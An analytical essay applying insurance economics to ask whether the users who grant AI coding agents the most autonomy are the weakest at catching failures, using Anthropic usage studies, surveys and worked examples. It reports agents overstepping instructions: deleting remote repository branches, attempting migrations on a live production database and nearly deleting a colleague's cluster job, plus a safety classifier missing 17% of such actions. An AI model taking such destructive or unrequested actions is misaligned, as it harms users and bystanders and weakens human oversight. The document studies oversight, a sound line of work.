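# Adverse selection in who grants AI agents the most autonomy

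## What the claim says and how to state it so that it can be tested

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, are a common kind. An agent's autonomy is how much the user lets it do before a person approves or checks it. Suppose two people use the same coding agent, and one reads every command before it runs and keeps backups, while the other does neither. The claim is about which of them grants the agent more autonomy.

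A developer who plans around the average user will underestimate the damage agents do if careless users grant them the most autonomy, and overestimate it if careful users do.

The worry is about people who cannot check an agent's work at all. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that users who build whole applications through conversation ("vibe coding") may be unable to review the code they get and therefore need secure defaults. That does not establish how much autonomy they grant. Someone who cannot read code might approve everything, or might be too nervous to leave the agent alone. Economic models support both possibilities. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes workers who verify poorly and rationally delegate too much. In the model in *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), available autonomy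 rises with a user's readiness to delegate, which can include knowledge of the task.

### How users grant autonomy

Autonomy is separate from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the user's role, from operator, where the agent has the least autonomy, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, where it has the most. A very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

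For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, originally stopped by default before each command or file change to ask for approval, a request called a permission prompt. These prompts are tedious, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Auto-approve lets the agent act without prompts. A user can make this less dangerous with a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from the network and the rest of the machine, but sandboxes take work to configure and interfere with tasks that need outside access.

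Auto-approve can also come with an automated check, a second program that reviews actions and blocks those that look harmful. In Anthropic's version, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, while a classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic removes so that they cannot influence its decision. The harms at issue are mundane. In the company's internal incident log, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another attempted migrations against a live production database.

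Whether such a check makes a user safer depends on how carefully that user already reads prompts. In an early test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic judged the check a substantial improvement for people who already skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who read each one carefully.

Anthropic has since made auto-approve with the automated check the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gave 14 August as the starting date for new sessions on individual and team plans. Before that date, users whose agents ran without prompts had chosen that setting. Users who never open the settings now get it too, so the informative choice for studying selection is switching the prompts back on.

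### Adoption, autonomy, detection and absorption

Discussions of risky users tend to conflate four things: adopting an agent, granting it autonomy, detecting its failures, and absorbing the losses from failures that go undetected.

Adoption is only the decision to use an agent, and it is growing fast. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. But a newcomer who approves every action individually counts as an adopter while granting almost no autonomy. Heavy use doesn't imply much autonomy either, since a person can run an agent all day and still read each approval prompt.

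The claim holds only if some people consistently grant agents more autonomy than others do. If autonomy depended only on the task, there would be no distinct group of heavy delegators (the users who grant the most autonomy) to worry about. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers to rate, on a five-point scale, how independently they let agents work in each of 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. This is decent evidence that autonomy depends partly on the person, but the ratings are self-reported, and about 70% of the variance comes from neither source, so the same person may well grant different amounts of autonomy from one task to the next.

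Detection ability is the probability that a user notices a harmful action in time to stop or undo it. The time limit depends on the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so for most actions a user who notices late can still repair something. (An AI model made those classifications, and an action that is reversible in principle may still be expensive to reverse.)

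How carefully someone reads is an incomplete measure of detection because people read different things. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. A command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so a careful code reviewer can miss it. A user who approves actions without reading them may also still be supervising. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise in a different way.

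Capacity to absorb loss is how well the user recovers after a failure, through backups, savings, expertise, insurance or legal recourse. Financial regulators distinguish this from the ability to spot trouble. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2021, lists low capability, such as poor numeracy, and low resilience to financial or emotional shocks as separate characteristics that put a customer at risk. An expert with no backup has capability without resilience, and a novice experimenting on a copy of a project has the reverse.

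### Selection and changes in behaviour

The terms for this claim come from insurance. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) describes adverse selection as occurring when the people willing to pay most for cover are those the insurer expects to cost most. Applied to AI agents, adverse selection means that users who are poor at detecting problems or less able to absorb losses grant the most autonomy. Advantageous selection is the reverse, where the most capable or best protected users grant the most.

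Both terms describe who chooses what, while moral hazard and risk compensation describe how people change after they have chosen. Moral hazard arises when someone takes less care because another party bears part of the loss, as when an employee stops reading commands because the company will restore any lost files. Risk compensation doesn't require another party. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines it as a behaviour that lowers the probability of an unwanted event and thereby induces another behaviour that raises it. An example is a user who turns on an automated check and then lets the agent work on a live database. The added risk may cancel only part of the check's benefit.

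The analogy with insurance is loose in one respect. An insurer that attracts high-risk customers pays their claims and can raise its price. When an agent deletes a user's files, the user often bears the loss, and no price adjusts to reflect the risk.

### The covariance between delegation and harm

To make the claim testable, let *a* be the number of actions a user delegates in a month. Let *h* be the uncaught harm per delegated action, counted for now as the number of harmful actions that get past both the user and any automated check. Each user's monthly harm is *a* times *h*, and the average over all users is

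E[*ah*] = E[*a*] E[*h*] + Cov(*a*, *h*)

E[*a*] and E[*h*] are ordinary averages. The claim is that the covariance, Cov(*a*, *h*), is positive, meaning that users who delegate more than average also tend to let more harm through per action. It would be negative if they tended to let less through.

Suppose an agent attempts one harmful action in every 1,000. Half the users catch 80% of these and half catch 20%, so *h* is 0.0002 for the strong half and 0.0008 for the weak half, with an average of 0.0005. The average user delegates 1,000 actions a month. The result then depends on how the two groups share out the delegation:

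| Actions delegated, weak group | Actions delegated, strong group | Uncaught harm, weak group | Uncaught harm, strong group | Average harm per user | Cov(*a*, *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The agent, average delegation and average detection are the same in every row, yet harm is nearly twice as high under adverse selection as under advantageous selection. An analyst who measured delegation in one sample of users and detection in another would get 0.50 for every row, because separate samples give the two averages but not the covariance. The test therefore has to measure both in the same people.

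A positive covariance would not prove that heavy delegators are poor at noticing failures. Uncaught harm per action is the rate of harmful attempts multiplied by the share that goes uncaught, and both can vary between users. If heavy delegators hand over messier jobs on more sensitive systems, their agents may attempt more harmful actions, which would make the covariance positive even if all users caught the same share.

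*h* may also change with *a*. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so these rates may be lower than they would be on a real project. The decline fits the idea that attention wears out, though some of it could also reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, if those were mostly fast clickers. The study measured fatigue from answering prompts, which auto-approve removes, so it does not show how attention changes when the agent runs without them.

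Suppose that all users are equally able. Anyone who delegates 500 actions catches 80% of the harmful ones, and anyone who delegates 1,500 catches only 20%, because there is too much to watch. If half delegate each amount, average harm is again 0.65 and the covariance is again 0.15. Only an intervention can distinguish this case from one in which users differ in ability. Limiting everyone to 500 actions would reduce harm to 0.10 per user if heavy delegation caused the inattention, but only to 0.25 if the heavy delegators were worse at catching harmful actions to begin with.

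Einav and Finkelstein describe the same problem in insurance data, where a correlation between cover and claims can come from adverse selection, moral hazard or both. Finding no correlation is also ambiguous, because moral hazard and advantageous selection can offset each other. Selection and moral hazard can also be linked. *Selection and Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reports that, in employer health insurance, the people whose medical use rose most with extra cover were also more likely to choose it. The equivalent for agents would be that the users whose attention drops most under auto-approve are also the keenest to turn it on.

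### Weighting harm by the capacity to absorb it

So far every uncaught failure has counted the same, and to the people who suffer them they are not the same. Let *w* be the loss from one uncaught failure, in hours of work. It is small for a user with good backups and large for a user without. The average loss per user is then

E[*ahw*] = E[*a*] E[*hw*] + Cov(*a*, *hw*)

and the new covariance need not have the same sign as the old one.

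In the earlier case, the weak group delegates 1,500 actions and the strong group 500. Suppose the weak detectors keep backups and lose 2 hours per uncaught failure, while the strong detectors keep none and lose 18. Each user in the weak group then loses 2.4 hours a month and each user in the strong group 1.8, an average of 2.1. If both groups delegated 1,000 actions, they would lose 1.6 and 3.6 hours, an average of 2.6. The unequal delegation therefore raises uncaught failures from 0.50 to 0.65 per user but lowers the average time lost. The claim holds here for detection but fails for absorption, because the people who delegate most are worse at noticing failures and better at absorbing them.

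If the strong detectors have the backups instead, so that the weak group loses 18 hours per failure and the strong group loses 2, the same shift in delegation raises the average loss from 7.4 hours to 10.9. A user who reads every command may not keep backups, so an analyst has to measure each habit separately.

The calculation also assumes that the person who chose the setting bears the loss, which is not always true. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague, in which case the colleague's backups would have mattered more than the user's.

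## Why weak supervisors might delegate more, or less

In an aside in a July 2025 blog post, *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, the technology writer Drew Breunig wrote that a novice using an app-building tool such as Lovable or v0 is "delegating like mad". Breunig cited no data but suggested that novices may be unable to supervise a coding agent, or may only be building a toy. The distinction matters because a novice who can't supervise the agent will miss important failures, whereas one building a toy has little to lose from them.

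### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the user can either read it first or let it run. Let *f* be the probability that the action is harmful, *d* the probability that the user notices the harm when reading a harmful action, and *L* the loss if a harmful action goes through. Reading prevents the loss only when the action is harmful and the user notices, so a review prevents an average loss of *f* × *d* × *L*. A user who wants to minimize expected losses, counting the effort of reviewing as a loss, skips the review when that effort exceeds *f* × *d* × *L*.

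If 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions causes a $500 loss, the expected loss is $0.50 per action. Reviewing an action then saves an average of $0.40 for a supervisor who catches 80% of harmful actions and $0.10 for one who catches 20%. If a review takes 15 seconds and the supervisor's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs $0.25. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile for the strong supervisor but not for the weak one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly describes shallow review of an agent's code changes as rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

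So poor detection is a reason to grant more autonomy. Expensive time is another, and experts often have the more expensive time.

| User | Cost of a review | Value of a review | Choice | Uncaught failures per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supervisor, $60 an hour | $0.25 | $0.40 | Reviews | 2 |
| Weak supervisor, $60 an hour | $0.25 | $0.10 | Skips | 10 |
| Strong supervisor, $120 an hour | $0.50 | $0.40 | Skips | 10 |
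| Weak supervisor, $20 an hour | $0.08 | $0.10 | Reviews | 8 |

If the strong supervisor earns $120 an hour and the weak one $20, the strong one grants more autonomy because their review time costs more. An analyst who tested both on spotting dangerous commands would therefore find advantageous selection. But counting uncaught failures would show that the strong supervisor lets more through per action, because they review less of what the agent does.

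Whether the weak supervisor delegates more also depends on how often the agent fails. At $60 an hour, the weak supervisor stops reviewing once the failure rate drops below 1 in 400, and the strong one stops once it drops below 1 in 1,600. The weak supervisor grants more autonomy only when the failure rate is between those two. Both supervisors review everything when the rate is higher and nothing when it is lower, so a gap measured with one model may disappear with the next.

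The evidence on experts looks inconsistent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 field observations and 99 survey responses, found that experienced developers did not let agents run completely autonomously. Anthropic later found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approved more often than beginners. Improvements in agents between the two studies could explain the difference, but so could the fact that "experienced" referred to software development in the first study and to Claude Code in the second.

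Breunig's second reason concerns *L*, the cost of a failure. If a failure costs $50 instead of $500, a review is worth only $0.04 even to the strong supervisor, so everyone skips it.

### When the user could do the work instead

The user can also do the job by hand. Suppose that people make no errors when they do. A weak supervisor who needs 25 seconds would spend $0.42 worth of time, less than the $0.50 expected cost of unchecked delegation, and so does the job by hand. Another who needs two minutes would spend $2.00 worth, and so delegates without checking. Although both are equally bad at catching failures, the first grants the agent no autonomy and the second grants it the most.

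Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Workers in their model differ in how reliably they verify an AI's output and how efficiently they do the task themselves. Weak verifiers who are inefficient at the task delegate without checking, weak verifiers who are efficient at it work by hand, and the rest delegate and check. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, the best choice is to delegate always or never, and a small difference in ability can switch a worker from one to the other. Training that slightly improves a worker's verification can therefore leave the employer worse off, because the worker may stop working by hand and start delegating while still missing too many errors.

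There is some evidence that weak supervisors delegate less, and some that they delegate more. The junior developers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) confined AI to small, targeted edits in codebases they knew, and some just coded a fix themselves when they knew what it was. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues studied people doing a less familiar task. They gave 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science 30 minutes and the same agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. Novices more often handed substantive decisions to the agent and struggled to evaluate its output. The dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that variable. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks predicted the substitute from the same variables that defined it, which gives high accuracy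 but no real information about who will leave.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. The sample is small, and the time limit made working by hand unattractive for everyone. Still, the two studies together suggest that an analyst should ask what a novice would do without the agent before predicting how much the novice will delegate.

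Studies differ on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Ma and colleagues cite research on customer support, consulting and coding in which less experienced workers benefited more, and other research in which experts did. Where experts gain more, they have more reason than novices to delegate heavily.

### Misjudging the agent or oneself

So far everyone has known the true values of *f* and *d*. Suppose the strong supervisor on $60 an hour thinks the agent fails once in 2,000 actions instead of once in 1,000. A review now seems worth $0.20, so the supervisor skips it, and the expected cost per action rises from $0.35 to $0.50.

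Weak supervisors who overestimate their own ability can delegate less. A supervisor who expects to catch 80% of failures but catches only 20% reads every action and pays $0.25 for a review worth $0.10. This user seems careful to anyone looking at the settings. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped participants find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

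Weak supervisors also have worse evidence about the agent. If both supervisors read everything, the strong one notices a failure every 1,250 actions and the weak one every 5,000. Unless missed failures come to light later, the weak supervisor will think the agent fails a quarter as often as the strong supervisor thinks it does. This pushes weak supervisors to grant more autonomy than even the review rule would justify.

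Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time such mistakes waste. In the model, the user chooses how long to check a draft. If the draft has an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. A missed error takes up *c* minutes later on, and a repair takes *R* minutes. Checking saves time only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds κ/(*c* − *R*), which is 0.85% when κ is 5, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10. A user who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but still checks a little, loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft. With *m* = 10, the loss is 33.5 minutes, even though the user measures a saving of about 12 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes.

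Under Lijo's formula for the best checking time, κ ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ) where *q* is the error rate, an analyst also can't use time spent reviewing to measure detection. Suppose one user needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and another needs 20. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the quick user checks for about 4 minutes and the slow user doesn't check at all. If 10% do, the slow user checks for 22 minutes and the quick user for 12, yet errors survive in 3.4% of the slow user's drafts and 0.85% of the quick user's. The weaker supervisor spends less time checking the more reliable agent and more time checking the less reliable one, but misses more errors with both.

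Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer checking figures in briefs that another AI had drafted. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. When Lijo told it the error rate was a tenth of the true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs with an undetected error rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer's prompt gave it explicit costs, which human users don't have, so this tests the model's logic but isn't evidence about people.

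### What insurance markets suggest

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden differences in quality can destroy a market. In one example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and owners sell only if the price is at least as high as the quality. At a price *p*, the cars on sale have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers would pay one and a half times the average quality, which is only 0.75*p*, so nobody buys at any price. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, healthier applicants drop out, and those who remain are increasingly sure they will need the insurance.

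Insurers can respond by offering a choice of contracts. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) assumes that customers know their own accident risk and insurers don't. If the market reaches an equilibrium, high-risk customers buy full cover, and low-risk customers accept partial cover at a lower price per unit. Insurers can't offer full cover at that lower price because high-risk customers would buy it too. A customer's choice of contract therefore reveals their risk, much as a user's choice of autonomy setting might reveal something about them.

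That result depends on customers differing only in risk, but they also differ in caution. In *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, de Meza and Webb (2001) point out that risk-tolerant people take few precautions and tend not to buy insurance. The people who do buy it may therefore be the safer ones.

Granting an AI agent autonomy is more like going without insurance than buying it. A cautious user keeps the permission prompts on, reads them and makes backups, while a risk-tolerant user may do none of these things. So the differences in risk tolerance that produce advantageous selection in insurance produce adverse selection in autonomy. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that the more risk-tolerant of 448 developers at Microsoft accepted more AI autonomy. This supports only half of the argument, because the survey asked what developers wanted from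 AI and did not measure whether the risk-tolerant ones caught fewer failures.

The most careful evidence that such forces can cancel out comes from American long-term care insurance. *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) followed about 5,000 older people from 1995 to 2000. A survey asked them at the start how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years. People who gave higher odds were more likely to hold insurance and more likely to enter a home, even after allowing for the insurers' own predictions. That is adverse selection, or possibly moral hazard. Yet the insured as a group entered nursing homes no more often than the uninsured.

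Differences in wealth and caution masked the effect. After again controlling for the insurers' predictions, Finkelstein and McGarry found that the wealthiest quarter were 13 percentage points more likely than the poorest quarter to be insured and about 4 points less likely to enter a nursing home. People who always wore a seat belt were 5 points more likely than others to be insured and 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home.

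The offsetting forces were stronger in Medigap, private insurance that fills gaps in Medicare (the public health insurance scheme for older Americans). *Sources of Advantageous Selection* (Fang, Keane and Silverman, 2008) found that, after controlling for the price of Medigap, people who had it spent about $4,000 less on medical care than people who didn't. Among people in similar health, those with Medigap spent about $2,000 more. Healthier people were more likely to buy the insurance, and cognitive ability mattered more than risk aversion in explaining why. People who scored higher on cognitive ability were both healthier and more likely to buy, while more risk-averse people bought more cover but weren't particularly healthy.

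Fang and colleagues define a source of advantageous selection as a trait that goes with more insurance cover and lower risk. For agents, the equivalent is a trait that goes with more autonomy and less harm. Wealth probably qualifies in terms of absorbing losses, because a rich user can easily bear a $500 mistake and so has less reason to check for one. Caution has the opposite effect. The effect of technical skill is less clear, because it helps a user set up a sandbox and run the agent freely inside it, but also makes each review more worthwhile. These effects could cancel out, as they did in long-term care insurance, so an analyst who finds no overall link between autonomy and losses should still look at each trait separately.

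### Who bears the cost

Adverse selection in the strict sense requires a second party who bears the consequences of the user's choice and can't tell risky users from safe ones. It isn't obvious who that party is when a user turns on auto-approve.

The agent's provider usually doesn't face adverse selection. In Caro-Burnett's model, the provider can't see how ready a user is to delegate, which meets half the condition for adverse selection, but its costs depend only on the interface and the autonomy it supplies. A reckless customer costs it no more than a careful one, so its problem is how to price the product line rather than how to avoid bad risks. This changes if the provider promises to compensate users for their agents' mistakes.

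Employers fit better because they bear losses and often can't see how carefully each employee checks. Huang and colleagues build their model around this gap. In the earlier example, if only $100 of a $500 loss falls on the employee, a review is worth $0.08 even to a strong supervisor, who then skips it at the employer's expense. This is moral hazard, and it becomes adverse selection as well if the employees who ask for the most autonomy are careless in ways the employer can't see. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were less likely to let AI act for them on tasks for which they felt accountable, which is consistent with people checking more when they expect to answer for the result.

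Huang and colleagues illustrate the conflict of interest with one clinician's record on 38 cases. With an AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time, but the share of cases with every diagnosis correct fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. They chose this clinician to show how to fit their model to data, so we can't infer from the example how common the pattern is.

Insurance against agents' mistakes fits the strict definition of adverse selection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that two similar-looking agents can carry very different risks depending on how humans oversee them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) warns that a flat price would attract high-risk users and drive away low-risk ones.

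Other people can also bear the loss, like the colleague whose computing job an agent nearly deleted. They never agreed to a price for the risk and can't refuse it, so this is an externality, a harm that a choice imposes on outsiders. It can be serious even if careless users don't grant the most autonomy, but it is worse if they do.

If the user alone bears the loss, there is no second party and no market to unravel. Weak supervisors may still delegate the most, and a developer needs to know whether they do to predict how much harm its agents will cause. But that doesn't mean they should delegate less. Making the weak supervisor in the first example read every action would prevent a fifth of the uncaught failures and leave that person $0.15 worse off per action. Requiring this would help the user only if the agent failed more often than once in 400 actions and the user didn't know it.

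## Measuring who grants autonomy

Which user appears to grant an agent more autonomy can depend on the measure. Suppose one user of a coding agent turns off permission prompts, watches the screen and types a new instruction after every few actions. Another keeps the prompts on, approves each one with barely a glance, and lets the agent decide what to build. The first user appears to grant more autonomy if an analyst counts auto-approved sessions, but the second does if the analyst counts the agent's actions per instruction or its share of the decisions.

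Those three measures come from usage logs. Researchers have also examined settings files, where users save rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and have asked people how much they would like to delegate. None of these methods measures how well a user catches failures. Each study therefore compares users by a trait such as experience, occupation or age, and its usefulness for testing the claim depends on how well that trait predicts a user's ability to catch failures or absorb losses.

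### Auto-approve and experience

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

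This would be advantageous selection if users with more sessions were better supervisors, but the number of sessions only measures familiarity with one product. An engineer with 20 years in software starts at zero, while someone who can't read code can pass 750 sessions after a few months of building apps. Approval prompts were also on by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users discovering the setting that turns them off.

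The users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who chose to keep using the agent. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who find an agent useless or alarming leave long before that, and they may be the ones who approved everything by hand.

The average auto-approve rate could double just because cautious users leave at a higher rate. Suppose that, of 100 new users, 80 auto-approve 10% of their sessions and 20 auto-approve 60%, for an average of 20%. If 8 users from the cautious group and 12 from the other reach 750 sessions, their average is 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. An analyst could test for this by checking how often the users who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50.

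The agent has also usually improved by a user's 750th session. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users would have had reason to check less even if their own skill had not changed.

The rise in interruptions is the best, though weak, evidence in these data that experienced users keep supervising. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

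The interruption rate per turn can also be misleading. Suppose a beginner interrupts 5% of turns that contain 5 actions each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns that contain 10 actions each. The beginner stops the agent once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.9 times, so the experienced user interrupts slightly less for the same amount of delegated work.

The task also affects how much people supervise. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical for anyone. Researchers comparing users therefore have to hold the task constant, or they may mistake people doing long tasks for lax supervisors.

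### Expertise and actions per prompt

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

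The study measures autonomy by the number of actions the agent takes per instruction the user types. A typical novice's instruction set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12, but much of that gap reflects differences in the work. After controlling for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

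Actions per prompt is a crude measure of autonomy because it ignores approvals. A user can read and approve each of 12 actions and still have typed only one prompt. The number also rises when users ask for more in each prompt. Someone who lists ten precise changes in one prompt will get more actions per prompt than someone who requests them one at a time, even if both have decided every detail.

The share of decisions left to the agent avoids that problem. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This share is related to the number of actions per turn. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning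 decisions. But the share gives choosing a software library the same weight as altering a live database.

Novices also got worse results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the work. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task may be enough to get most of the benefit.

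The users whose prompts set off the most work also succeed most often, which looks like advantageous selection. But failing to finish a task is different from missing a harmful action. Anthropic defined an abandoned session as one that failed without producing any code, so a novice who abandons one has mostly lost time, and knows it. It is worse when a user accepts a broken result without noticing the problem and leaves satisfied. That session could even count as a verified success, because the user's explicit approval is part of the evidence.

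A deeper problem is that the expertise rating partly measures supervision. Claude based it on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A skilled engineer who types "fix this" and leaves Claude unsupervised may therefore get a low rating, while an equally skilled colleague who asks for tests and spots a mistake gets a high one. Because the rating excludes some careless experts from the expert group, it can't show whether skilled people stop checking when they delegate heavily.

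An independent measure of skill, such as a test taken before the session, would solve this. The closest measure in the study is occupation, which Claude inferred from clues such as file names and vocabulary in about 70% of sessions. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of their sessions, and people in other jobs did so in 26%. Among sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. So a user without a programming job is not necessarily a weak user, but these figures don't measure whether that user would notice a dangerous command.

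Both of Anthropic's studies draw their Claude Code results from interactive sessions, in which a person is present to type instructions. Non-interactive use, where a script starts the agent, makes up a substantial share of activity, and many of the users who grant the most autonomy probably run agents this way.

### Permission settings

A settings file records what a user has allowed an agent to do without asking. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one covering only the command that runs a project's tests. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python. Those rules are nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

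Rules are only one way to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

The 62% is a share of users, and it includes anyone who ever turned off prompts for even one harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so frequent users count for more. If a tenth of users ran half of all sessions and started half of those with prompts off, they would account for the entire 25%. By these figures, high autonomy was common before it became the default, but they don't separate novices from experts or people with backups from people without.

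A user who keeps permission prompts on isn't necessarily supervising the agent. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Most of the prompts are probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness. But some users who keep prompts on may be granting almost as much autonomy as those who turned them off.

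Saved rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may keep approving out of fatigue. A settings file would not show whether someone saved a rule while tired and working in a sandbox, or after careful thought on a machine that holds customer data.

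A rule in the file also doesn't always apply. When Anthropic's automated check is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest rules but leaves them in the file. An analyst who reads only the file will then overestimate how much the agent can do without review.

### Who adopts agents

Claude Code users are a small and technical group. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers a broader population, using a probability sample of 1,106 employed American adults. Of these, 20% reported that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. Light editing could mean that the output was good or that nobody read it closely, so Epoch AI cautions against using the amount of editing as a direct measure of quality, and it is no better as a measure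 of supervision.

Three larger datasets show who adopts AI tools, though not how much autonomy they grant. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the AI company Perplexity. People in richer and more educated countries were more likely to adopt the agent or use it actively, as were people in digital and knowledge-intensive work. If these users have more savings and skill, this points towards advantageous selection. But a country's average income reveals little about which of its residents use the agent.

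In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) tried to measure delegation by occupation. They collected about 888,000 "skills" from the code-hosting site GitHub. A skill is a file of reusable instructions that teaches an agent a particular job, so writing one shows more commitment than trying a chatbot. They then calculated how closely the skills resembled the official task descriptions of 748 American occupations. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

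With each doubling of the wage, the score rises by about 0.025 among occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, but falls by about 0.013 among those that require a master's or more. If higher-paid workers could absorb losses more easily, the direction of selection would therefore reverse in occupations that require a master's or more.

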